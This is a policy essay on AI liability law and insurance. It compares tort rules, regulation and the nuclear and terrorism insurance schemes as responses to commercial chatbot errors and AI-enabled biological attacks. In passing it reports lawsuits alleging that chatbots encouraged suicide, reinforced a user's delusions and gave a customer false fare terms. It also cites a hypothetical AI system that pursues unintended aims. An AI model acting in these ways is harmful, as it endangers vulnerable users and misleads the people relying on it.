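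Product liability covers harm from defective products. In the United States, it combines strict liability with rules that resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. A developer might be liable if its model behaved less safely than users could legitimately expect. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts decide that AI models are products, product liability would not cover harm from models used only internally, stolen weights or many free releases, because these involve no sale.

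Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money or feelings. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a shopper, she may recover nothing, since the developer generally has no duty to protect her from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill this gap by borrowing from the law on fraud and other deliberate wrongs. He would also let a victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the AI malfunctioned egregiously, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide.

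### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell proposes deciding which harms to leave to the courts by comparing liability with safety regulation on four points: whether private parties or public authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. The table applies these points to the two kinds of AI harm.

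| | Commercial harm | AI-enabled biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | The business, which has the transcripts and complaints | Developers know their models, governments know more about attackers, and nobody knows the odds |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually | Not for a mass-casualty outbreak |
| Might it escape suit? | Often, if each loss is small | Probably, if investigators can't trace the attack to a model |
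| Running costs | Courts handle only the disputes that arise, while a regulator would have to supervise every business with a chatbot | A regulator could supervise the few leading developers cheaply, but not more than a thousand biological tools |

For commercial harm, liability looks better on knowledge, ability to pay and running costs, but people may not bother to sue over $600. If only one customer in ten claims, the retailer expects to pay $60 for each error, and the $50,000 review system saves it only $6,000. Courts could restore the incentive to prevent errors by awarding ten times the loss to those who sue, or by letting customers sue as a group.

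After a biological attack, defendants may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape suit, and both possibilities favour regulation. Developers understand their models better than officials do, which normally favours liability, but liability can also discourage them from learning more. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's own test results can help a plaintiff prove that it knew of a danger, and may expose it to punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation that punish the defendant. A diligent company can cite the same tests as evidence of care, so liability also gives companies some reason to test. Even so, a rule that requires testing avoids the risk that liability will discourage it.

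Shavell's 1983 working paper concludes that regulators should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), finds that neither regulation nor liability is always better, and that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack information, and liability gives weak incentives when injurers may avoid a suit or be unable to pay. On this view, a government that licensed powerful biological models would still have reason to let victims sue a licensed developer for carelessness that regulators missed.

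### A firm that can't pay

Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $600 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, so for society it is well worth the cost. But the firm can pay at most $300 billion before going bankrupt. The precaution therefore reduces the firm's expected liability by only 0.1% of $300 billion, or $300 million a year, so the firm declines to spend the $600 million.

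A precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by Δ*p* is worthwhile for society if *c* < Δ*p* × *H*. A self-interested firm under strict liability instead compares *c* with Δ*p* × *A*, where *A* is the most it can pay and is smaller than *H*. In this example, the firm will reject any such precaution that costs between $300 million and $1 billion a year, although society would benefit from it. The firm would have to be worth $600 billion to break even on the $600 million precaution. Its calculation is the same whether the harm is $1 trillion or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

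Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a firm better incentives than strict liability, because a careful firm may owe nothing. Suppose the annual chance of the harm is 0.3% without the precaution and 0.2% with it, and a court would excuse the firm only if it had taken the precaution. A firm that skips the precaution expects to lose 0.3% of $300 billion, or $900 million a year. Taking it costs $600 million and reduces the firm's expected loss in court to nothing, so the firm takes it.

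This result holds only if courts are predictable. If the firm thinks it has an even chance of losing the case despite its care, it expects to pay another $300 million a year in damages, and the precaution no longer saves it money. The result also depends on the initial risk. If the precaution cut the annual chance from 0.15% to 0.05%, the firm would expect to lose only $450 million without it and would do better to skip it. A negligence rule therefore narrows the judgment-proof problem but doesn't remove it.

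Companies respond to more than financial incentives. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the sums it had to pay, and executives may fear losing their own wealth and status if the firm collapses. Other factors weaken deterrence. A firm that has already caused a ruinous harm may take greater risks while it waits for judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. They also worry that the companies quickest to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from taking a risk it doesn't recognize.

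### Connecting an attack to a model

Even a company with unlimited money would pay nothing if the victims could not show that it was legally responsible. If someone used an AI system to cause an outbreak, the developer could argue that this person's crime broke the chain of responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies would find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen the use of their systems for biological weapons, since several have publicly warned of the danger and tested for it.

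But foreseeability is a flexible concept, and courts have sometimes protected companies from liability for easily predictable crimes. American states disagree, for example, about whether gun manufacturers should be liable for mass shootings. They may also disagree about AI developers, in which case victims of the same outbreak could have a claim in one state but not in another.

Victims would also have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model's help. Suppose that a given kind of attacker succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine and 3% of the time with an AI model. Of every three attackers who succeed with the model, two would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that a particular success depended on the model is one in three. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. The victims would lose on these numbers alone, even though the model raised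 the attacker's chance of success by half.

If the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *R*, and never makes anyone less likely to succeed, the probability that a successful attack would have failed without it is 1 − 1/*R*. This exceeds one half, the usual threshold for proving causation, only if *R* is greater than two. If *R* is 1.5, the probability is one third. Courts could then make the developer pay a third of the losses, which would give a solvent firm the right incentive but depart from the usual all-or-nothing rule. Evidence about the particular attacker could also change the result. If his records showed that he was stuck for months until the model corrected a particular mistake, a jury might reasonably conclude that he would otherwise have failed.

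Such records are more likely to exist for some sources of help than for others. An attacker might use two chatbots, a downloaded model, published papers and a former colleague's advice. If only one chatbot company kept its logs, victims would sue that company, even if most of the useful help came from elsewhere. A company that fears this has a reason to keep fewer logs, which would also make misuse harder to detect in time. Here too, liability may not work at all without a direct rule, in this case on keeping records.

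### Punitive damages for near-misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for that danger earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. LawAI, a research institute, explains in a commentary that no court could enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe, so courts have to hold the developer responsible for the risk in a "near-miss" case, while the developer can still pay.

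In the earlier example, a $1 trillion disaster leaves $700 billion unpaid after the firm has spent its $300 billion. Suppose that for each such disaster, the same weakness in the model causes 100 smaller incidents, each with losses of $10 million. Adding $7 billion of punitive damages to each smaller case would collect the unpaid $700 billion. If the $600 million precaution reduces both kinds of incident in the same proportion, it prevents one smaller incident every ten years, which saves the firm $700 million a year in punitive damages. Adding this to the original $300 million makes the precaution worth $1 billion a year to the firm, the same as its value to society.

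The calculation fails if smaller incidents are rare. With one near-miss for every disaster, the punitive award would have to be $700 billion, which the firm could not pay either. Weil has agreed in an online discussion that his framework would not work well if decision-makers expected few warning incidents.

Biological misuse may cause very few small outbreaks before a large one. An attack that made a few people ill before the outbreak died out might be comparable to the near-miss in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, in which an AI system reveals its unintended aims before it can do great harm, though that near-miss arises from the system's own behaviour rather than from misuse. Attempts that the police stop, or that fail in the laboratory, would be more common and would also reveal something about the danger, but without an injured person there is usually nobody who can sue.

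Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the example, a firm could save $700 million a year with a cheap filter that stopped the once-a-decade near-misses but did nothing to prevent the disaster. Weil concedes the point in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online essay. He answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the catastrophic risk are correlated. A court would then have to estimate that correlation, which is at least as hard as estimating the probability of an outbreak.

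American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $7 billion punitive award on a $10 million loss would be 700 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would therefore need a different legal basis, such as a statutory penalty or a risk charge, unless the Court changed its position.

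### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk (Harvard College, 2026). He argues that negligence examines how carefully a company carried out an activity but not whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. If no known precaution would have prevented an AI system's harmful behaviour, a court cannot identify one that the company failed to take.

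Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite an unreasonable danger can be careless. American courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could apply the same reasoning to a developer that published a model's weights when it could have offered guarded access. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

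His main objection to strict liability is that it makes a company pay for all the harm its model causes, although it receives only part of the benefit. For example, most people who ask a chatbot for the safe dose of a common medicine are helped by the answer, but a few might use it to harm themselves. A developer that has to pay in every such case may prefer the model to refuse, even if answering does more good than harm. Weil would offset this with subsidies for the beneficial uses of AI. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's incentive to refuse that particular question, and officials could hardly set a separate subsidy for each kind of answer.

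A narrower rule would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens without human help. Ramakrishnan accepts that this capability is abnormally dangerous, but he doubts that courts could clearly decide which less extreme capabilities qualify. Existing doctrine also offers little support for such a rule. Courts have generally not applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to companies that sell dangerous things for others to use, and one influential restatement of American law excludes any activity in common use. As more developers build models with dangerous capabilities, the activity becomes harder to call uncommon, even if the danger is growing.

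A legislature could override these doctrines. The objection about lost benefits is also weaker for biology than for medical advice in general, because some pathogen-related requests have few peaceful uses. Bankruptcy is the stronger objection, because it limits what any strict liability rule can do. A developer that would lose $300 billion with or without the precaution gains nothing in court by taking it, whereas under negligence the precaution might save the company.

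### Liability for releasing weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, propose a more specific rule. Developers who published a model's weights or failed to protect them from theft would be liable for catastrophes above a set threshold of deaths or economic damage, no matter who caused them. The owner of a nuclear plant similarly pays for accidents regardless of fault. The rule addresses a problem in ordinary law, where responsibility might fall on an unknown person who removed the safeguards from a published model and shared the result.

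Under this scheme the developer would have to buy insurance before releasing the weights, and would face severe criminal penalties for releasing them without it. Premiums would rise with the model's biological capabilities, so a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra. Gopal and colleagues expect developers to hire good outside evaluators, because insurers would charge less when they were more certain of the risk. Lawmakers would only have to define a catastrophe and require evidence that its risk was known, without specifying the tests.

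Some policy analysts object that developers can't monitor a model or prevent its misuse once they have released it. That is true, but it seems a better argument for assigning responsibility at release, when the developer still has a choice. Other objections are more serious. A rule that counts only losses ignores the benefits of open release, which can help independent researchers study a model's safety and reduce the power of a few large companies. Small developers and university laboratories might be unable to afford insurance for useful biological tools, and a developer in another country might ignore the requirement.

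The proposal also depends on insurers being willing to offer a price, which van der Merwe and colleagues warn may be impossible for risks of such uncertain size. If no insurer would sell a policy, the criminal penalty would turn the liability scheme into a ban on releasing the weights. That might be the right policy for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it would be a precautionary rule triggered by insurers' reluctance to sell cover. If lawmakers instead capped the developer's liability, as Gopal and colleagues allow, the judgment-proof problem would return, because the developer would not have to pay for harm above the cap, just as a firm cannot pay damages beyond its assets.

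Ramakrishnan suggests different penalties. Legislatures could make a developer liable for extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose a harm, or had not employed independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for that failure. Their wealth would cover almost none of the losses, but the prospect of losing it might affect their decisions more than the prospect of the firm going bankrupt. These penalties would apply to specific omissions that a court can identify, and would give developers a reason to look for danger.

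He nevertheless concludes that liability can't be the main protection against the largest harms. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate the risks of these capabilities under independent supervision. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, is a modest step toward such a requirement.

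### Commercial claims in court

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers financial loss when someone reasonably relies on careless information.

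Liability worked in this case much as the theory predicts. The airline controlled the website, could have corrected the answer at little expense and was able to pay. Ramakrishnan reports that a California statute has since barred a similar excuse, so defendants there cannot avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, made a much larger claim when it sued Google in 2025. It alleged that the AI-written summaries in Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, and it sought at least $110 million. Here Google built the system itself, and Wolf River was not its customer. Unlike Air Canada's case, this one also raises the question of how a court should apply defamation law, which considers what a speaker knew or should have known,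 to a sentence that no person wrote.

The largest of these sums is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries to obtain training data. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and a federal judge gave it preliminary approval that month. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the total could have reached about $75 billion.

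A group action can combine many modest losses into a sum that matters to a large developer. It worked against Anthropic because the plaintiffs could identify the books, the law already set a range of damages and the company could afford the settlement. A $1 trillion outbreak would cost more than 600 times as much as that settlement, and its victims would have neither of the first two advantages.

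### The new European product rules

The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI systems, as a product. The new rules are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of personal data will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. American courts have left open whether software is a product.

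The directive also makes proof easier by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These provisions could help someone injured by a medical chatbot whose inner workings only the developer understands. They would not help Moffatt or Wolf River, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses and only individuals can claim under it.

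Under the directive, a company whose product was defective can't reduce its liability merely because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. This partly addresses the problem that an attacker's crime poses for victims' claims, but victims would still have to persuade a court that a model was defective because it helped an attacker. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may exclude many of the biological tools that researchers share. It doesn't ensure that a company has enough assets to pay claims from a whole continent.

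### Suits over suicide and violence

American courts are now considering AI companies' liability for bodily harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model a day before a rival product from Google. OpenAI answered in November that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and had taken reasonable steps to make it safe. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company on a single day that month.

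The earlier cases against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, went further. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself proceed with most of her claims, and was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. A settlement can compensate a family and worry other developers, but it gives later courts no ruling on whether the company was at fault.

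The suits may already have changed what companies do. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine complaint, and Character.AI later stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Lawmakers and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to liability. The changes still fit the theory, because the harm was visible, the plaintiffs could identify the product, and the developers had something they could fix.

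Suits over users' violence against other people are the nearest test of liability for a third party's crime. In December 2025 a bank sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the model's release while knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. The mother, unlike Adam Raine, was not the user. The court may therefore have to decide whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger whom a user attacks, and whether the son's crime relieves the developer of responsibility. The suit by the man who accuses his wife of poisoning him with ChatGPT's help raises the same issues.

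A victory for these plaintiffs would make it easier for victims of an outbreak to sue, though it would not settle their case. The bank's complaint alleges that a chatbot encouraged a disturbed man's beliefs. A biological attacker would probably already intend harm and try to hide this from the model, so the dispute would be about technical help and whether the developer should have detected his purpose. The poisoning suit may be more similar in that respect. A defeat could matter more, because if a court held that developers owe no duty to the victims of their users' crimes, victims of an outbreak might lose before anyone examined the evidence.

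All these cases involve harm to a limited number of people and defendants with the money to pay for it. They can show whether courts are willing to hold developers responsible, which is most of what a regulator needs to know about commercial harm. But no verdict of this size can show whether liability would make a developer spend $600 million a year to prevent an outbreak whose damages it could never pay. If a company skipped such a precaution and no outbreak followed, there would be no victims to sue it.

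## How earlier dangerous technologies were handled

Governments and scientists have had to manage several dangers too large for lawsuits to control. They relied almost entirely on precaution for recombinant DNA and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The US Congress combined licensing with insured liability for nuclear power. After the attacks of September 2001, it agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism.

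### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria with new genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Nobody had evidence either way. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

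In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA. More dangerous experiments would require stronger physical barriers and bacteria less able to survive outside the laboratory. The most hazardous experiments were put off. By several accounts, the threat of liability helped to produce these precautions, because participants became readier to accept limits after lawyers described what an accident could cost them in court.

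The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Biologists then did many of the experiments without causing harm, and tests of the suspected dangers were reassuring. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The pause itself delayed research by about seven months, though the containment rules held back some work on tumour viruses for years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions were unnecessary. The restrictions didn't stop the new industry from making human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

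Asilomar is probably the best example of scientists loosening a precaution as they learned more. But they were worried about accidents, whose likelihood they could study in a secure laboratory, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Weakened bacteria protect the public from a careless researcher, but much less from someone who wants to cause an outbreak and can choose a different organism.

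NIH enforces its guidelines through conditions on research grants rather than criminal law. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing these guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old, with a policy that covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, whoever funds it. A similar condition could reach the university groups that make biological design tools, but a large AI company that needs no grants could ignore it.

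### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape or that someone might copy the work. A US advisory board asked two journals to withhold details, then changed its mind after seeing revised papers. Both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, the researchers paused such experiments for about a year.

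Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped fund the work, argued that its benefits outweighed its risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of the research, objects in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis. Two later estimates of the risk differ by a factor of at least three million, so they could support almost any policy. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing such work would start a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year. Fouchier replied that he would expect an infected worker to pass on the virus less than once in 33 billion years.

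In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH later exempted ten of the 21 affected projects, and ended the pause in December 2017, once officials had a procedure for reviewing projects individually. A broader policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement. The deadlines he set for it passed without a new policy, Reason (2025) reported that September. Meanwhile, funding agencies had suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it seems an odd main target for a rule about pandemics.

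The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the consequences for society could be serious. If such an outcome is only a possibility, an independent board must review the project before an agency can fund it. Relevant experts must consider the possibility more than trivial, and outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. Most philosophical defenders of precaution recommend a plausibility test of this kind.

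The test may be hard to apply. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in a magazine report republished by Huxiu that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, a professional body, argues that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its members have an interest in the funding, but the drawback is real. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended until the agency has written its detailed rules, which are due in mid-November. Nobody can tell how many outbreaks, if any, either pause prevented.

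Here too, the government enforces its rules mainly through funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. There is a partial exception for a list of dangerous agents and toxins, but federal rules otherwise don't cover most privately funded research. A university that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its current federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

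Such a university may also be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf, and damages can reach three times its loss. If a laboratory obtained a $2 million grant by falsely certifying that its work was outside the ban, it might have to pay $6 million, plus penalties. Unlike an ordinary tort claim, a claim over false safety statements doesn't require an injured victim, and the sums are small enough to collect.

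The 2026 policy places few restrictions on AI. Researchers may use federal money to build models and to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on a government list. The policy's restrictions apply once a researcher proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. The U.S. government also plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology.

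### Nuclear power

Private companies hesitated to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because a single accident could ruin them. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The study rated such an accident very unlikely, but there was no operating record from which to calculate the odds. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability at $560 million, which was 8% of the study's worst-case estimate for property damage alone.

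Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
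| Surcharge if those layers may not suffice | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the insurers would pay the first $500 million. The reactor owners would then owe $100 million for each reactor, including reactors not involved in the accident. The owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so victims might wait more than four years for the full sum.

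The scheme covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage as well as by the operator's mistakes. That makes it a useful precedent for misuse, because victims can be compensated without finding a culprit who can pay. The insurance also protects suppliers and contractors who might share the blame, so the companies have less reason to fight over who was at fault.

The Price-Anderson Act worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and over the following decades they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exceeded the private insurance layer, so the shared payments above that layer and the cap on total liability are untested. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would total about $70 billion, more than four times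 the American cap.

The liability scheme's contribution to safety is also hard to separate from that of regulation. Reactor operators need a federal licence, and inspectors can visit every plant and order it to shut down. Congress used liability mainly to compensate victims and reassure investors, and left most prevention to the regulator.

### Copying Price-Anderson for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The most developed proposal to copy the nuclear liability scheme is Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout would make developers of the most advanced models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might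 define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the type of threat, including biological weapons.

Liability would be strict, exclusive (victims could claim only from the developer, not from the other companies that supplied or used the model) and limited (the law would cap the total).

Developers would also have to carry insurance, partly because they would be unable to pay the damages after a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the fastest developers may be overconfident. Trout thinks insurance would also counter this, because developers would have to pay for the risk now, at a price set by a more cautious insurer.

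He also expects insurers to do some of a regulator's work. With no record of past disasters, they would have to model how one could happen and inspect their customers. Competing insurers often neglect safety research because their rivals benefit from it too. A risk this large would force insurers into a single pool, as in the nuclear industry, and the pool would keep the benefit of its research.

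The nuclear precedent gives some support to the idea that insurers can improve safety. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the plant owners' mutual insurer requires its members to join. Trout reports that the institute once got two executives dismissed by passing on warnings they had ignored. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) credits fire insurers with founding the body behind many American fire codes, but finds that cyber insurers never developed a reliable way to verify their customers' security.

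The main objection to Trout's proposal is that capping liability subsidises risk, because the public bears any damage above the cap. Economists' estimates of this subsidy for nuclear power vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor each year in a 1990 paper, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. An estimate for AI would be even less certain.

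Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. A legal cap well above what developers could afford would therefore make them pay for more of the risk than they do now, provided insurance were compulsory. The precaution in the earlier example lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Under ordinary strict liability, it saves a developer that can pay $20 billion an expected $20 million a year. Under a $200 billion cap, with an insurer that prices the risk accurately, it would reduce the developer's annual premium by about $200 million.

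But the same cap has the opposite effect on a richer company. The saving for the earlier firm with $300 billion would fall from $300 million a year to $200 million. Trout suggests that raising the limit far above $200 billion would make companies reduce their activity rather than take more care. Yet some developers of advanced models have market values above $1 trillion, so the limit might have to be much higher to exceed what any developer could pay. His reply to the subsidy objection may therefore not hold for the largest technology companies, although it works for a start-up.

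The calculation also assumes that insurers can tell whether a developer has taken the precaution. If they can't, careful and careless developers will pay the same premium. It is also unclear whether anyone would sell the insurance. After almost seventy years of experience with reactors, the nuclear pool offers $500 million per site, and $200 billion is 400 times as much. Trout would have the government cover risks that are strictly uninsurable, but at that scale the government might bear most of the risk, which would leave insurers with less money at stake and less reason to inspect.

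It is also hard to decide when the policy pays. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that insurers and their customers may dispute what counts as an "AI incident". After an outbreak, a developer could deny that its model made any difference, whereas a reactor operator can't plausibly deny that radiation came from its plant.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies without charging for it separately. The attacks cost them more than $30 billion. Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and most states let insurers exclude it from commercial policies. Insurers knew how much another attack might cost but could not reliably estimate when one would come. Owners of large buildings struggled to find coverage, and lenders were reluctant to finance projects without it.

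Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. It requires insurers to offer their commercial customers terrorism cover and provides a federal backstop, under which the government pays part of the largest losses. Under the 2019 extension, the backstop applies when an attack costs the industry more than $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses.

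An insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million. When total losses are below a threshold, the Treasury must recover its spending through surcharges on later policies. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the insurers nor the government has to pay more.

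Terrorism cover became widely available again after Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, and by 2024 the government had paid no claims under it. But the government charges insurers nothing in advance for its promise to share their losses, so they and their customers receive a subsidy even in years without an attack. The act also doesn't require anyone to make an attack less likely, a task Congress left to the police, the intelligence agencies and a new airport security service. Insurers may still exclude biological attacks from many policies, so the compensation is incomplete too.

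Since 2016 the Treasury has also used the program to ask insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The exercise became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest participants, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, estimated losses were more than $240 billion, over twice the act's annual limit.

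Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, including biological ones. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Officials could learn from it which losses insurers would pay and which would fall on hospitals, employers and the state. Insurers would estimate the damage from a hypothetical outbreak, but they would still not know how likely such an outbreak was or how much an AI system had changed the odds.

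### Reactors, servers and downloads

How much of this a government could copy for AI depends largely on where the model runs.

| | Nuclear reactor | AI model on its developer's servers | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many? | 94 operating in the United States | A few leading developers | Any number of copies |
| Can officials inspect it? | Yes, at a known site | Yes, if the law gives them access | They can test a copy but can't find all the users |
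| Can anyone shut it down? | The regulator can | The developer can | No |
| Can investigators trace the harm? | Usually, from the radiation | Perhaps, from the developer's logs | Often not |

A model on its developer's servers is enough like a reactor that the nuclear industry's combination of regulation and insurance makes sense for it. A regulator could require safety tests and records before release, and compulsory insurance could provide money for victims. Shared payments after a disaster might work too. If five developers had to raise $15 billion, each would pay $3 billion, so each would have a reason to worry about the others' safeguards. The developers might use their inspection body to keep out smaller competitors, so a government would have to supervise it.

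Published weights are much harder to fit into this scheme. An inspector who found a fault in one reactor could order repairs at every similar plant, but nobody can repair all the copies of a downloaded model. A licence or insurance requirement would have to apply at release. Even then, a national pool that collects money from American companies would not discipline a foreign developer whose free model helped cause an outbreak in the United States.

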